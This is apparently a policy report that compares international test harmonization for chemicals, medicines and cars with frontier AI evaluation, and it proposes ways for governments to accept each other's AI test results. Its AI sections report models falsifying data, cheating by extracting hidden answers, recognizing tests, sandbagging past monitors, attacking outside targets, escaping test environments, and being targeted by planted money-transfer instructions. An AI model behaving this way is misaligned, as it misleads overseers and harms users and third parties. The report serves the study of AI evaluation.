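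More difficult amendments take longer. A Regulation that took effect in January 2021 let cars drive themselves in slow motorway traffic, at up to 60 km/h. An amendment raising the limit to 130 km/h took effect two years later, which is quick for a change of that importance. The planned rules on automatic braking for pedestrians at night are taking longer. GlobalAutoRegs reports that they should take effect in September 2028, with a transition period until 2030 or 2031.

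### Bringing in another country

A country can join the 1958 Agreement quickly, because the Agreement takes effect for a new party 60 days after that country deposits the necessary document with the United Nations. Belgium joined less than three months after the Agreement first took effect, and Hungary, on the other side of the Iron Curtain, joined in July 1960. But a government that wants to issue approvals also needs an authority and testing services that can do the work, and building those can take years.

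MAD is slower because a newcomer's monitoring programme has to pass an evaluation first. Thailand, the latest full adherent, completed the process 23 years after the OECD opened it. The agreement between the EU and the United States on inspecting medicine factories was the slowest, taking 21 years to cover every EU country even though both sides had experienced inspectors throughout.

At the ICH, the obstacle was membership rules. Canada and Switzerland took part as observers from 1990 but didn't join the steering committee until 2014, according to ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021). A lack of skill in regulating drugs can't explain Canada's 24-year wait. After the 2015 reform let in more regulators and industry groups, membership rose from eight to 13 in a year.

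### Why some regimes moved faster

A scandal can get governments to start harmonizing their rules, but it can also lead them to quickly write different ones. The OECD's binding Decision on test data came five years after American investigators began to uncover the Industrial Bio-Test fraud. But after companies withdrew thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, in the early 1960s, governments tightened their drug laws separately, and the ICH spent much of the 1990s reconciling the differences.

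Starting with a few founders that have similar regulators also helps. The ICH began with three regions, each with an established drug regulator, and produced nearly 30 guidelines in its first decade. The factory inspections are a counterexample, since they involved only two parties, which already had much the same idea of a well-run factory. The difficulty was that a regulator gives up far more control by relying on someone else's inspectors than by agreeing on a text about drug testing.

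Industry pressure over repeated testing costs fits the chemicals programme best as an explanation. The OECD lists strong industry support among the reasons for the programme's success, although it is assessing its own work. The explanation fits the ICH less well than one might expect, because the European Commission provided the main push. The companies' interest may better explain why they kept paying for the work than why it began.

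MAD clearly benefited from the OECD Council, an existing body that could make an agreement on test data legally binding on governments without a new treaty. The GHS had no such body, and most countries still weren't using it more than 20 years after its first edition. But the ICH changed practice through its guidelines even though, as the EMA points out, it was only a conference for its first 25 years. Its members already controlled access to most of the world's market for new drugs, so companies had to follow what they agreed. A body whose members lack that control probably needs legal power more.

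Mature science speeds up work on individual methods, as the OECD's quick additions to existing guidelines show. But governments can agree on rules while the science is unsettled. WP.29 set up its working party on automated vehicles in 2018 and adopted global rules for self-driving cars eight years later. Nobody had a complete set of tests for such cars, so the drafters relied on safety cases instead.

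Five regimes are too few to separate these causes, especially since most had several at once. All five also survived, and attempts that failed early may have had the same advantages. Still, having similar founders seems to matter most for agreeing on a text, while legal power or control of a large market seems to matter most for getting countries to act on it. Starting small probably helps too. The OECD calls its programme a focused initiative that grew progressively, and it now warns that harder topics and more participants could slow consensus.

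### Aligning requirements in an emergency

Drug regulators moved much faster when COVID-19 appeared. On 18 March 2020, about ten weeks after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities held an online workshop on what evidence companies needed before testing a vaccine in people. The regulators agreed that companies didn't first have to show that a vaccine protected animals from the disease. They still wanted animal data on safety and the immune response, but companies could use some results from earlier vaccines made with the same technology.

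Even this was too late for the first trial. The first volunteer had received Moderna's vaccine two days before the workshop, with the FDA's permission.

Companies developing COVID-19 vaccines overlapped stages that they would normally do one after another, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The FDA accepted about two months of follow-up for emergency authorization of Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine, compared with about six months for full approval. Companies still ran large trials. Pfizer and BioNTech's had more than 40,000 participants, and the virus was spreading so widely that the trial produced a result within months. Britain, the United States and the EU all authorized the vaccine in December 2020.

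Much of what made this possible already existed. Companies and regulators had used the ICH's clinical trial guideline since the 1990s and its dossier format since 2003. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years, and the FDA and the EMA could already legally authorize a medicine on early evidence. The regulators mainly had to agree on how to apply existing standards to one disease.

When the coronavirus mutated, regulators drew on another precedent, their long-standing approach to yearly changes in flu vaccines. In March 2021, about three months after Britain announced the alpha variant, regulators from Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland issued joint guidance on updated vaccines. A company that had already shown that its original vaccine worked could compare antibody levels instead of running another large trial.

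The pandemic delayed some of the OECD's projects, including the liver enzyme test, because laboratories couldn't do the experiments on time. Although the vaccine regulators had aligned many of their requirements, they still made their own decisions. Britain and the EU authorized AstraZeneca's vaccine within about a month of each other, but the United States never authorized it.

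## How tests of frontier AI differ from tests of chemicals, medicines and cars

A chemical test that takes years to adopt is still useful because the chemicals haven't changed. But developers release new frontier AI models every few months, so a test can become too easy before regulators have agreed on it. AI testers can repeat a test far more reliably than toxicologists can, but they have little evidence that the test is relevant to the hazard.

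### Exact copies and complete logs

An AI tester can start every run from an exact copy of the model, change one sentence in the instructions and see what difference it makes, whereas a toxicologist can't return a rat to its state before the first dose. The test is also software, so a second laboratory can run the same code instead of guessing what a vague protocol meant. No animals die in these tests, and regulators would have only a few developers to deal with.

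Repeating a test is also quick. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had three days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety testing document OpenAI published with the model. When the instructions explained the harm that false data would do, the model falsified no data in 20,000 runs. By the formula behind the ICH's guideline E1, the true rate under those conditions is probably below 0.015%, a far lower limit than a drug company can get from 1,500 patients.

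Testers can keep a log of everything the model wrote and did, then score the same runs again if somebody proposes a better scoring rule. The log often includes the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. But chains of thought may be getting less informative. OpenAI found that Astra's tended to be shorter than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and revealed less about misbehaviour. Astra was also much better at following instructions about what its chain of thought should look like.

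### No models known to be dangerous

To calculate a test's sensitivity, testers need reference cases already known to be hazardous, as the experts on skin allergy had. Nobody has an agreed set of AI models that can help a novice make a biological weapon, and finding out for certain whether a model can would mean letting a novice try. Testers can use older, weaker models as harmless references to estimate how often a test raises a false alarm, but not how often it would miss a dangerous model.

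Researchers can build some reference models themselves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity during a test, and it behaved as it did with real users. Because they had trained the behaviour into the model, they knew what a successful method should find. This is like adding a known amount of poison to a sample before sending it to a laboratory. However, behaviour that researchers add on purpose may be easier to find than behaviour that develops by itself.

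Cyber tests have the clearest right answers, because an attack on software either works or doesn't. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. On a similar test, ExploitGym, Astra scored only 42.4%. OpenAI was concerned that the models might already have encountered the older flaws, so it built a newer version of ExploitBench. Even a perfect score doesn't measure how many real companies a criminal could break into with the model's help.

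### One model, two scores

Results also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Testers do much of this through the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, or standard set of scored tasks, in which a model must work out unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

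| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

Five weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

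ARC Prize now reports both scores. The score from the standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and the other shows what a model can do with features its developer designed for it. Scores from different harnesses can't be compared. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% even though the two scores came from different harnesses.

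For a dangerous capability evaluation, the higher score is usually more relevant, because a serious attacker will look for the best tools available. OpenAI had good reason to look for settings that raised its puzzle scores, but a developer has less reason to do so when a higher score might put its model over a danger threshold. Outside testers should therefore probably do some of the elicitation.

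The wording of the task can matter as much as the harness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises. When the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, the model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Two laboratories that phrased the rules differently could report rates of 12% and 0.4% for the same model.

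### What counts as success

METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
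|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The usual rule of counting a stolen answer as a failure makes sense for measuring software work, since the model hasn't done the work. But stealing the answer takes skill at getting around restrictions, which evaluators might want to count in a cyber evaluation. METR still judged that the model wouldn't fully automate AI research, partly because of other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. A government that accepted this conclusion would be relying on METR's judgement as much as on its measurements.

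Definitions can change results just as much. In one test of GPT-5, the measured rate of deception fell from 57% to 2.1% after Apollo Research adopted a stricter definition, according to its *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*.

Some tests also contain errors or are run incorrectly. In June 2026 the research organization Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the test wrongly. Other corrections barely change the score. Anthropic, another developer, found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached some answers on a web search test in unintended ways. After the company blocked the leaks and reran the 11 affected problems, the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

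### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models by asking them which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rank the test as more test-like 76 to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

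These figures show what models can do when asked. To find out whether models think about being tested unprompted, researchers count how often the chain of thought mentions a possible test. OpenAI reports counts from Apollo and from its own tests, which replay the last step of past coding tasks in a simulated workspace.

| Setting | Model | Runs that mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
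| Apollo's tests, second-highest reasoning | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, second-highest reasoning | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Replay of 54,218 coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Replay of the same tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Original coding work | Several models | 0.76% |

The last row covers real work, so it roughly shows how often models mention a test when there isn't one. These rates can also be low in artificial tests. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026), rates stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates. One model's rate in one test is therefore a poor guide to other tests.

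A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found a signal in each that distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which responses would contain one. Counting remarks in the chain of thought therefore probably misses many cases in which a model recognizes a test.

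Evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which researchers manipulated the internal signal of this awareness and changed how often models complied with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that such remarks had little effect on behaviour. Anthropic thought the effects in Claude Opus 4.8 were modest.

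In OpenAI's replay, Astra got 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed signs of awareness that it was being tested, the difference was about 57%. Awareness that the models put into words therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, although unstated awareness still could.

Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra weren't substantial evidence either way, because the model so often mentioned being tested and the testing period was so short. Heidari and colleagues mention an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a different frontier model's alignment for a similar reason.

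In dangerous capability evaluations, the main concern is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, the model could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect it. This isn't evidence that the model sandbags without being told to. A high score is still good evidence of a dangerous capability, provided the model didn't cheat, but a low score, which is the result a developer would want other countries to accept, is weaker evidence of safety.

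### How long a test stays useful

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in six months. ARC Prize released it in March 2026, according to the blogger Simon Willison. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a different one.

The hardest part of FrontierMath, called Tier 4, stayed useful for longer. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 98% for Astra. Epoch AI corrected the problems between those dates, so the two scores aren't exactly comparable, but the test was useful for little more than a year. The OECD's quickest projects, which only add to existing guidelines, take about that long.

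A test that models have mastered can still be useful if experts agree that the task marks the start of serious danger, because a perfect score shows that a model has passed that point. But once every new model gets a perfect score, regulators can't use the test to tell which are more dangerous, or by how much. Toxicologists don't have this problem, because new pesticides aren't steadily more poisonous than old ones.

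### What counts as the same model

A pesticide's chemical structure identifies it. The equivalent for an AI model is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Testers can check whether two copies of a model have identical weights, but even if they do, an old test result may no longer apply.

| Change after the test | Does the old result still apply? |
|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | Not necessarily, even if the name stays the same |
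| Users get new tools or a better harness | A low score may no longer apply, although the weights are identical |
| Users can let the model reason for longer | A low score may no longer apply |
| Someone removes the safeguards | Only if the testers also tested the model without them |

A regulator who receives a foreign test result would need to know which version of the model was tested. METR received two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, the final one and a "railfree" one, which presumably lacked some safeguards. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra. OpenAI warns that the scores it reports for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first launched.

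Repeating every test after every change would be impractical, so testers need a rule for which changes require new tests. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it treated the model as a low-risk step from an earlier one because it had found no risk-relevant changes in what the model could access, how it was built or what its training rewarded. METR's approach resembles the change control plans for medical software, except that METR judged the changes after the developer had made them.

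*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Euro NCAP's car safety ratings also expire, but only after six years.

### Tests that can't be published

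The OECD publishes its Test Guidelines so that any laboratory can follow them. But publishing a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen could teach readers how to make one. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because the questions and answers may end up in the data developers use to train the next model.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Fewer people can spot a wrong answer, and foreign governments have to trust a test they may not be allowed to see. Secrecy may not always make scores more meaningful, either. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which developers compete on benchmarks. Keeping the test questions private brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. The simulation is highly simplified, and they treat it as a source of ideas to test.

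Developers also have secrets to protect. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR writes that this review didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A government deciding whether to accept a report like this from abroad would have to consider what the developer could have kept out of it.

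### Keeping the model inside the laboratory

Good Laboratory Practice includes rules to prevent contamination of a study, but AI testers also have to contain the model they are testing. In 2026 models under evaluation got into real computer systems outside their test environments, so a badly run test can cause the kind of harm it was meant to measure. The closest precedent for containment rules is probably the safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Countries have a direct interest in each other's containment rules, because a model that escapes a test in one country can attack computers in another.

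After one of these incidents, OpenAI introduced stricter controls on training and evaluations. It later strengthened the isolation of Astra and similar models, encrypted copies of them, and added monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a run.

AISI avoided the danger in its hacking exercises by simulating the network and using other AI models to make up the responses to Astra's commands. But Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. AISI therefore couldn't tell whether the model would attack real targets. Testers also can't assume that a model attacks only when it is right about being in a simulation, because in earlier incidents other developers' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do.

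## What frontier AI testing could borrow now

By November 2026 governments had set up a network of AI testing institutes, run three joint tests and signed several statements about common standards. None of this obliges a government to accept another's test results. The regimes for chemicals, medicines and vehicles suggest five steps toward mutual acceptance, and governments could take most of them separately.

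### Three joint tests

The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. According to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*, the members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it.

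The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot test in 2024. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third tested agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks by themselves. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes what the institutes did.

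One strand covered fraud and leaks of private information. Singapore ran two models through simulated tasks in nine languages. In some tasks, the agent had to read a file in which the testers had hidden an instruction to send the user's money to someone else. Most of the other institutes translated tasks and checked the automated scoring, and France and South Korea also ran their own variations.

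*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines each member's role in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of the three. Canada's case suggests that a lack of money can't be the whole explanation, and both countries may have chosen their roles. The automated scoring in the third exercise was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India isn't a member, and Kenya had no control over the scoring tools.

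Britain led the other strand, on hacking. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The testers gave two unnamed models, E and F, puzzles from two public collections, InterCode and Cybench, and measured how much each setting affected the results.

| What the testers changed | What happened |
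|---|---|
| The puzzle collection | Model E solved 67.5% of InterCode and 10.5% of Cybench |
| The instructions to the agent | On InterCode, Model E fell to 62.0% at worst and Model F fell from 56.5% to 50.8%, but the combined analysis found no significant effect |
| The temperature, which controls how random the output is | Model E did worse at high settings, while Model F barely changed |
| The limit on how much text the model could process | Doubling it made almost no difference |
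| The tool for running Python code | Without it, the models usually found a way round, but Model F processed 120 times as much text on InterCode |

The institutes wanted to study testing methods, and they seem to have divided the work between them. Their work wasn't a ring trial, in which they would all have run the same test to see whether their results agreed.

### Agreements and declarations

Governments can test unreleased models mainly because developers let them. In August 2024 the American institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. Later that year it tested a model from each company jointly with the British institute. Neither government promised to rely on the other's results. Britain's access is also voluntary. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science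 and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers to obtain models among the gaps in British law.

Britain and Canada have come closest to mentioning recognition. In a plan reproduced by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, they agreed to work on compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". That wording covers security practices, such as how a company guards its models against theft, rather than test results. On testing, they promised only to explore "coordinated evaluation activities".

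In September, 22 political leaders called for common standards, independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could verify compliance. The call isn't binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France didn't sign it, Hindustan Times reports.

Britain and France signed the Paris declaration on 9 November, along with seven other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publishing the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardized format, and to creating a shared public repository. They didn't agree to accept each other's findings. The French group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*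 (Stanciuc, 2026). BetaKit reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta haven't signed it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning their own standards body, which OpenAI confirmed on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The details come from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and no founding document appears to be public. The companies hope to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight, and are modeling it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models and certify outside auditors, according to press reports summarized in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). This could become a form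 of recognition if governments came to rely on those auditors, but none has yet committed to doing so.

### Accept test records but not approvals

Under MAD, a government accepts a qualifying rat study from abroad but still decides for itself whether to approve the pesticide. Members of the AI network could similarly agree to accept each other's test records, perhaps starting with Britain and Canada. If the British institute had tested a specific model version under stated conditions, Canada wouldn't ask the developer to repeat those runs. It could still request a different test, or the same test with better tools.

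High scores are the easiest results for another country to accept. If the British records show a model breaking into a well-defended simulated network, Canadian testers would learn little by repeating the test. Low scores are weaker evidence, although developers would gain most from having them accepted.

The first obstacle is that a full log might reveal how to attack a system or how the developer built the model, and the developer may have given it to one government under a confidentiality agreement. The scheme would be failing if governments formally accepted foreign records and then asked for nearly identical tests under another name, so from the start the network should collect developers' complaints about repeat requests.

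### Inspect the testers, then the inspectors

Governments trust foreign toxicology laboratories because national inspectors visit them and the OECD evaluates the inspectors. Inspectors of AI testing organizations could check that each organization keeps every log, records which version of the model it received and contains the model safely. They could also rescore a random sample of recorded runs. Rescoring would be much easier than checking a rat study, but it would work only if the organization had also kept its failed and abandoned runs.

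Brundage and colleagues propose a programme to accredit auditors, along with a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. They model the non-profit on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, and they want governments to approve its standards. A national body of this kind could do the first inspections. The network could then send inspectors from other members to watch it at work, as the FDA watched European medicine inspectors.

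The first obstacle is that the inspectors would have no agreed rules to inspect against. They would also have to understand AI testing but not work for the organizations they inspect, and few people meet both conditions. Even a good inspection would leave some things unchecked. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest. They think the top two aren't yet feasible.

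It would be a bad sign if no organization ever failed an inspection, or if staff or journalists kept finding problems at organizations that had recently passed.

### Run a ring trial on one model

The OECD asks several laboratories to run the same method on the same coded samples before it adopts a Test Guideline. The AI network could do this with a single frozen model. At least three institutes would run the same tasks with the same code, without seeing each other's results. In a second round, each would use its own harness and try to get the highest score. The first round would show whether the institutes could reproduce a result, and the second would show how much scores depended on the testers' skill. The organizers could also include a model trained to underperform deliberately, without telling the institutes, to see which of them noticed.

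The third joint exercise shows why each institute would need several attempts. With one set of instructions, Model E's score on InterCode had a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points between attempts. If two institutes each ran the puzzles once, chance alone would put their scores more than 12 points apart about one time in 20, and the gap between Models E and F was only 11 points. If each institute averaged five attempts, that 12-point difference would fall to between 5 and 6 points. Seah and colleagues found that going from five attempts to ten added little.

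The first obstacle is getting one developer to give several governments the same unreleased model at the same time. The institutes could practise on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but then they wouldn't learn how well their methods work on the most capable systems. Elon Musk has suggested that competing developers test each other's models before release. That would bring in skilled testers, but they would have an interest in the result.

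The trial would have failed if the institutes' results had differed as much as those of good and bad models do. It would also be worrying if the institutes agreed only because the lead institute had run everything on its own platform. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the model and lead part of the work. Doing so would also make agreement between the institutes more convincing.

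### Agree on a common file

The signatories of the Paris declaration have already promised a standardized format, so this is probably the step governments will take soonest. The precedent is the Common Technical Document, which put every medicine's test results in the same order. The AI network could draft the equivalent, with at least these contents:

- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on
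- the harness, the tools and the full instructions
- the number of attempts, including any the testers threw out
- the scoring rule, and how it treats cheating
- anything the developer asked the testers to remove.

Technical settings belong there too. For example, Model F seems to have been less affected by high temperatures because other settings already limited its choice of words. Someone who saw only the temperature might conclude that the model itself was more stable.

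The obstacle is agreeing on which findings are sensitive and who decides. If each government and developer decides this separately, files with the same headings may omit different findings. A working format would let an institute repeat a test from the file alone. The format would be failing if institutes still had to ask each other what had been done, or if each country added its own long annex.

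### Leave thresholds and release decisions national

The EU and the United States share pesticide data but still disagree about atrazine. Governments could likewise share evidence about an AI model but decide separately how much risk to accept. After the remote meeting about the Paris declaration, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*.

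On 10 November Australia announced that it would require frontier AI companies to allow independent evaluation and would propose a new regulator to enforce this. The government hasn't yet decided which models to cover, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The proposed regulator could use foreign test records and still make its own decision.

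The first obstacle is that refusing to approve an AI model protects a country less than refusing to approve a pesticide. Australia can keep a weedkiller out of its rivers by banning it, but a model released elsewhere can still help a criminal attack Australian computers. The approach would be failing if developers released models in the most permissive country first and stricter governments found that their refusals changed little.

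Some people therefore want decisions to be international as well. The September call mentions an institution that could convene governments when models cross defined capability thresholds. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, to monitor national rules. Countries without certified rules couldn't import the most advanced AI chips. This proposal would require much more agreement between governments than MAD does.

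### What acceptance would save

The OECD's reasoning about pesticides also works for AI. In a hypothetical example, a full campaign of dangerous capability tests costs *C*, and three more governments would each repeat a share *r* of it. If they accept the first government's results instead, they save 3*rC* in total.

If *C* is $3 million and *r* is 40%, acceptance saves 3 × 0.4 × $3 million = $3.6 million per model, or $21.6 million a year with six new models a year. If inspections and the common file cost $5 million a year, the scheme pays for itself when *r* is above about 9%.

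The same formula works for other resources:

| Resource | First campaign | Saved by acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $3 million | $3.6 million |
| Expert work | 40 tester-weeks | 48 tester-weeks |
| Delay before release | 4 weeks | 4.8 weeks if the three governments test in turn, 1.6 if they test at once |

For now, *r* is probably close to zero in most countries, because few governments require such a campaign. It would rise if more governments passed laws like the one Australia is planning.

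The formula also counts every repeated test as waste, which is less true of AI models than of pesticides. If one campaign would miss a real danger 20% of the time, two independent campaigns would both miss it only 4% of the time. The benefit is smaller in practice because testers who use similar tools tend to miss the same things. Governments would gain more by accepting the first campaign's results and using some of the time saved to test in a different way.

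### What is in short supply

Money is probably the least scarce of these resources for developers. Belfield expected the largest training runs to soon cost billions of dollars, so a few million for testing wouldn't stop a release. Smaller governments may find it harder to pay, but money alone wouldn't enable them to test. Adan and colleagues describe a medical AI study that used ultrasound scans from African institutions and ran on one consumer graphics card. The African partners still didn't design the evaluation or analyse the results. They lacked specialist staff, institutional support and authority over the study.

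Calendar time matters more, since Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, but a developer can fix that by giving testers the model earlier. Expert testers are harder to find quickly. Brundage and colleagues consider increasing their number without lowering quality to be one of the most urgent problems in AI auditing.

Access to the model is the most basic constraint on testing, and developers usually decide who gets it, for how long and whether testers can examine the model's internal workings. The strongest argument for governments accepting each other's test results may be that a developer would let one or two trusted institutes examine a model much more closely than it would let ten. But if those institutes lost access, every government that relied on them would lose its evidence at once.

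### The dispute over timing

Hardly anyone is asking for binding acceptance of AI test results right now. Those who want to move early mostly ask for common standards, as the 22 leaders do, or for standards that make recognition possible, as Britain and Canada do. The precedents support moving early, since the ICH spent years reconciling drug laws that countries had written separately. Australia hasn't written its rules yet, so it would be easier to agree on terms now.

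Others worry that fixing methods now would lock in poor tests. The British AI Security Institute's plans fit this view. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute aims to establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, and it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. Seah and colleagues also put methods ahead of results because agent testing is so new. The risk of locking in poor tests is a strong reason not to write today's hacking puzzles into a treaty, but a much weaker reason to delay rules on keeping logs or identifying the model, which would still be useful after the puzzles are out of date.

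A third group fears that developers will control the standards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests from companies also lobbying for new regulations, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He worried that they would entrench the companies already at the frontier. At the ICH, drug companies help draft guidelines but only regulators can adopt them, a check that the three developers' planned body would lack.

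Governments want to keep some security tests secret. Britain and Canada plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Six of the AI network's ten members, including Kenya and Japan, don't belong to that partnership. The Paris promise to publish covers only non-sensitive findings. Other countries are therefore least likely to see in full the results they most need, such as whether a model can help build a weapon. They could be asked to trust a one-line conclusion from a foreign institute, which is much less than a chemical regulator gets under MAD.
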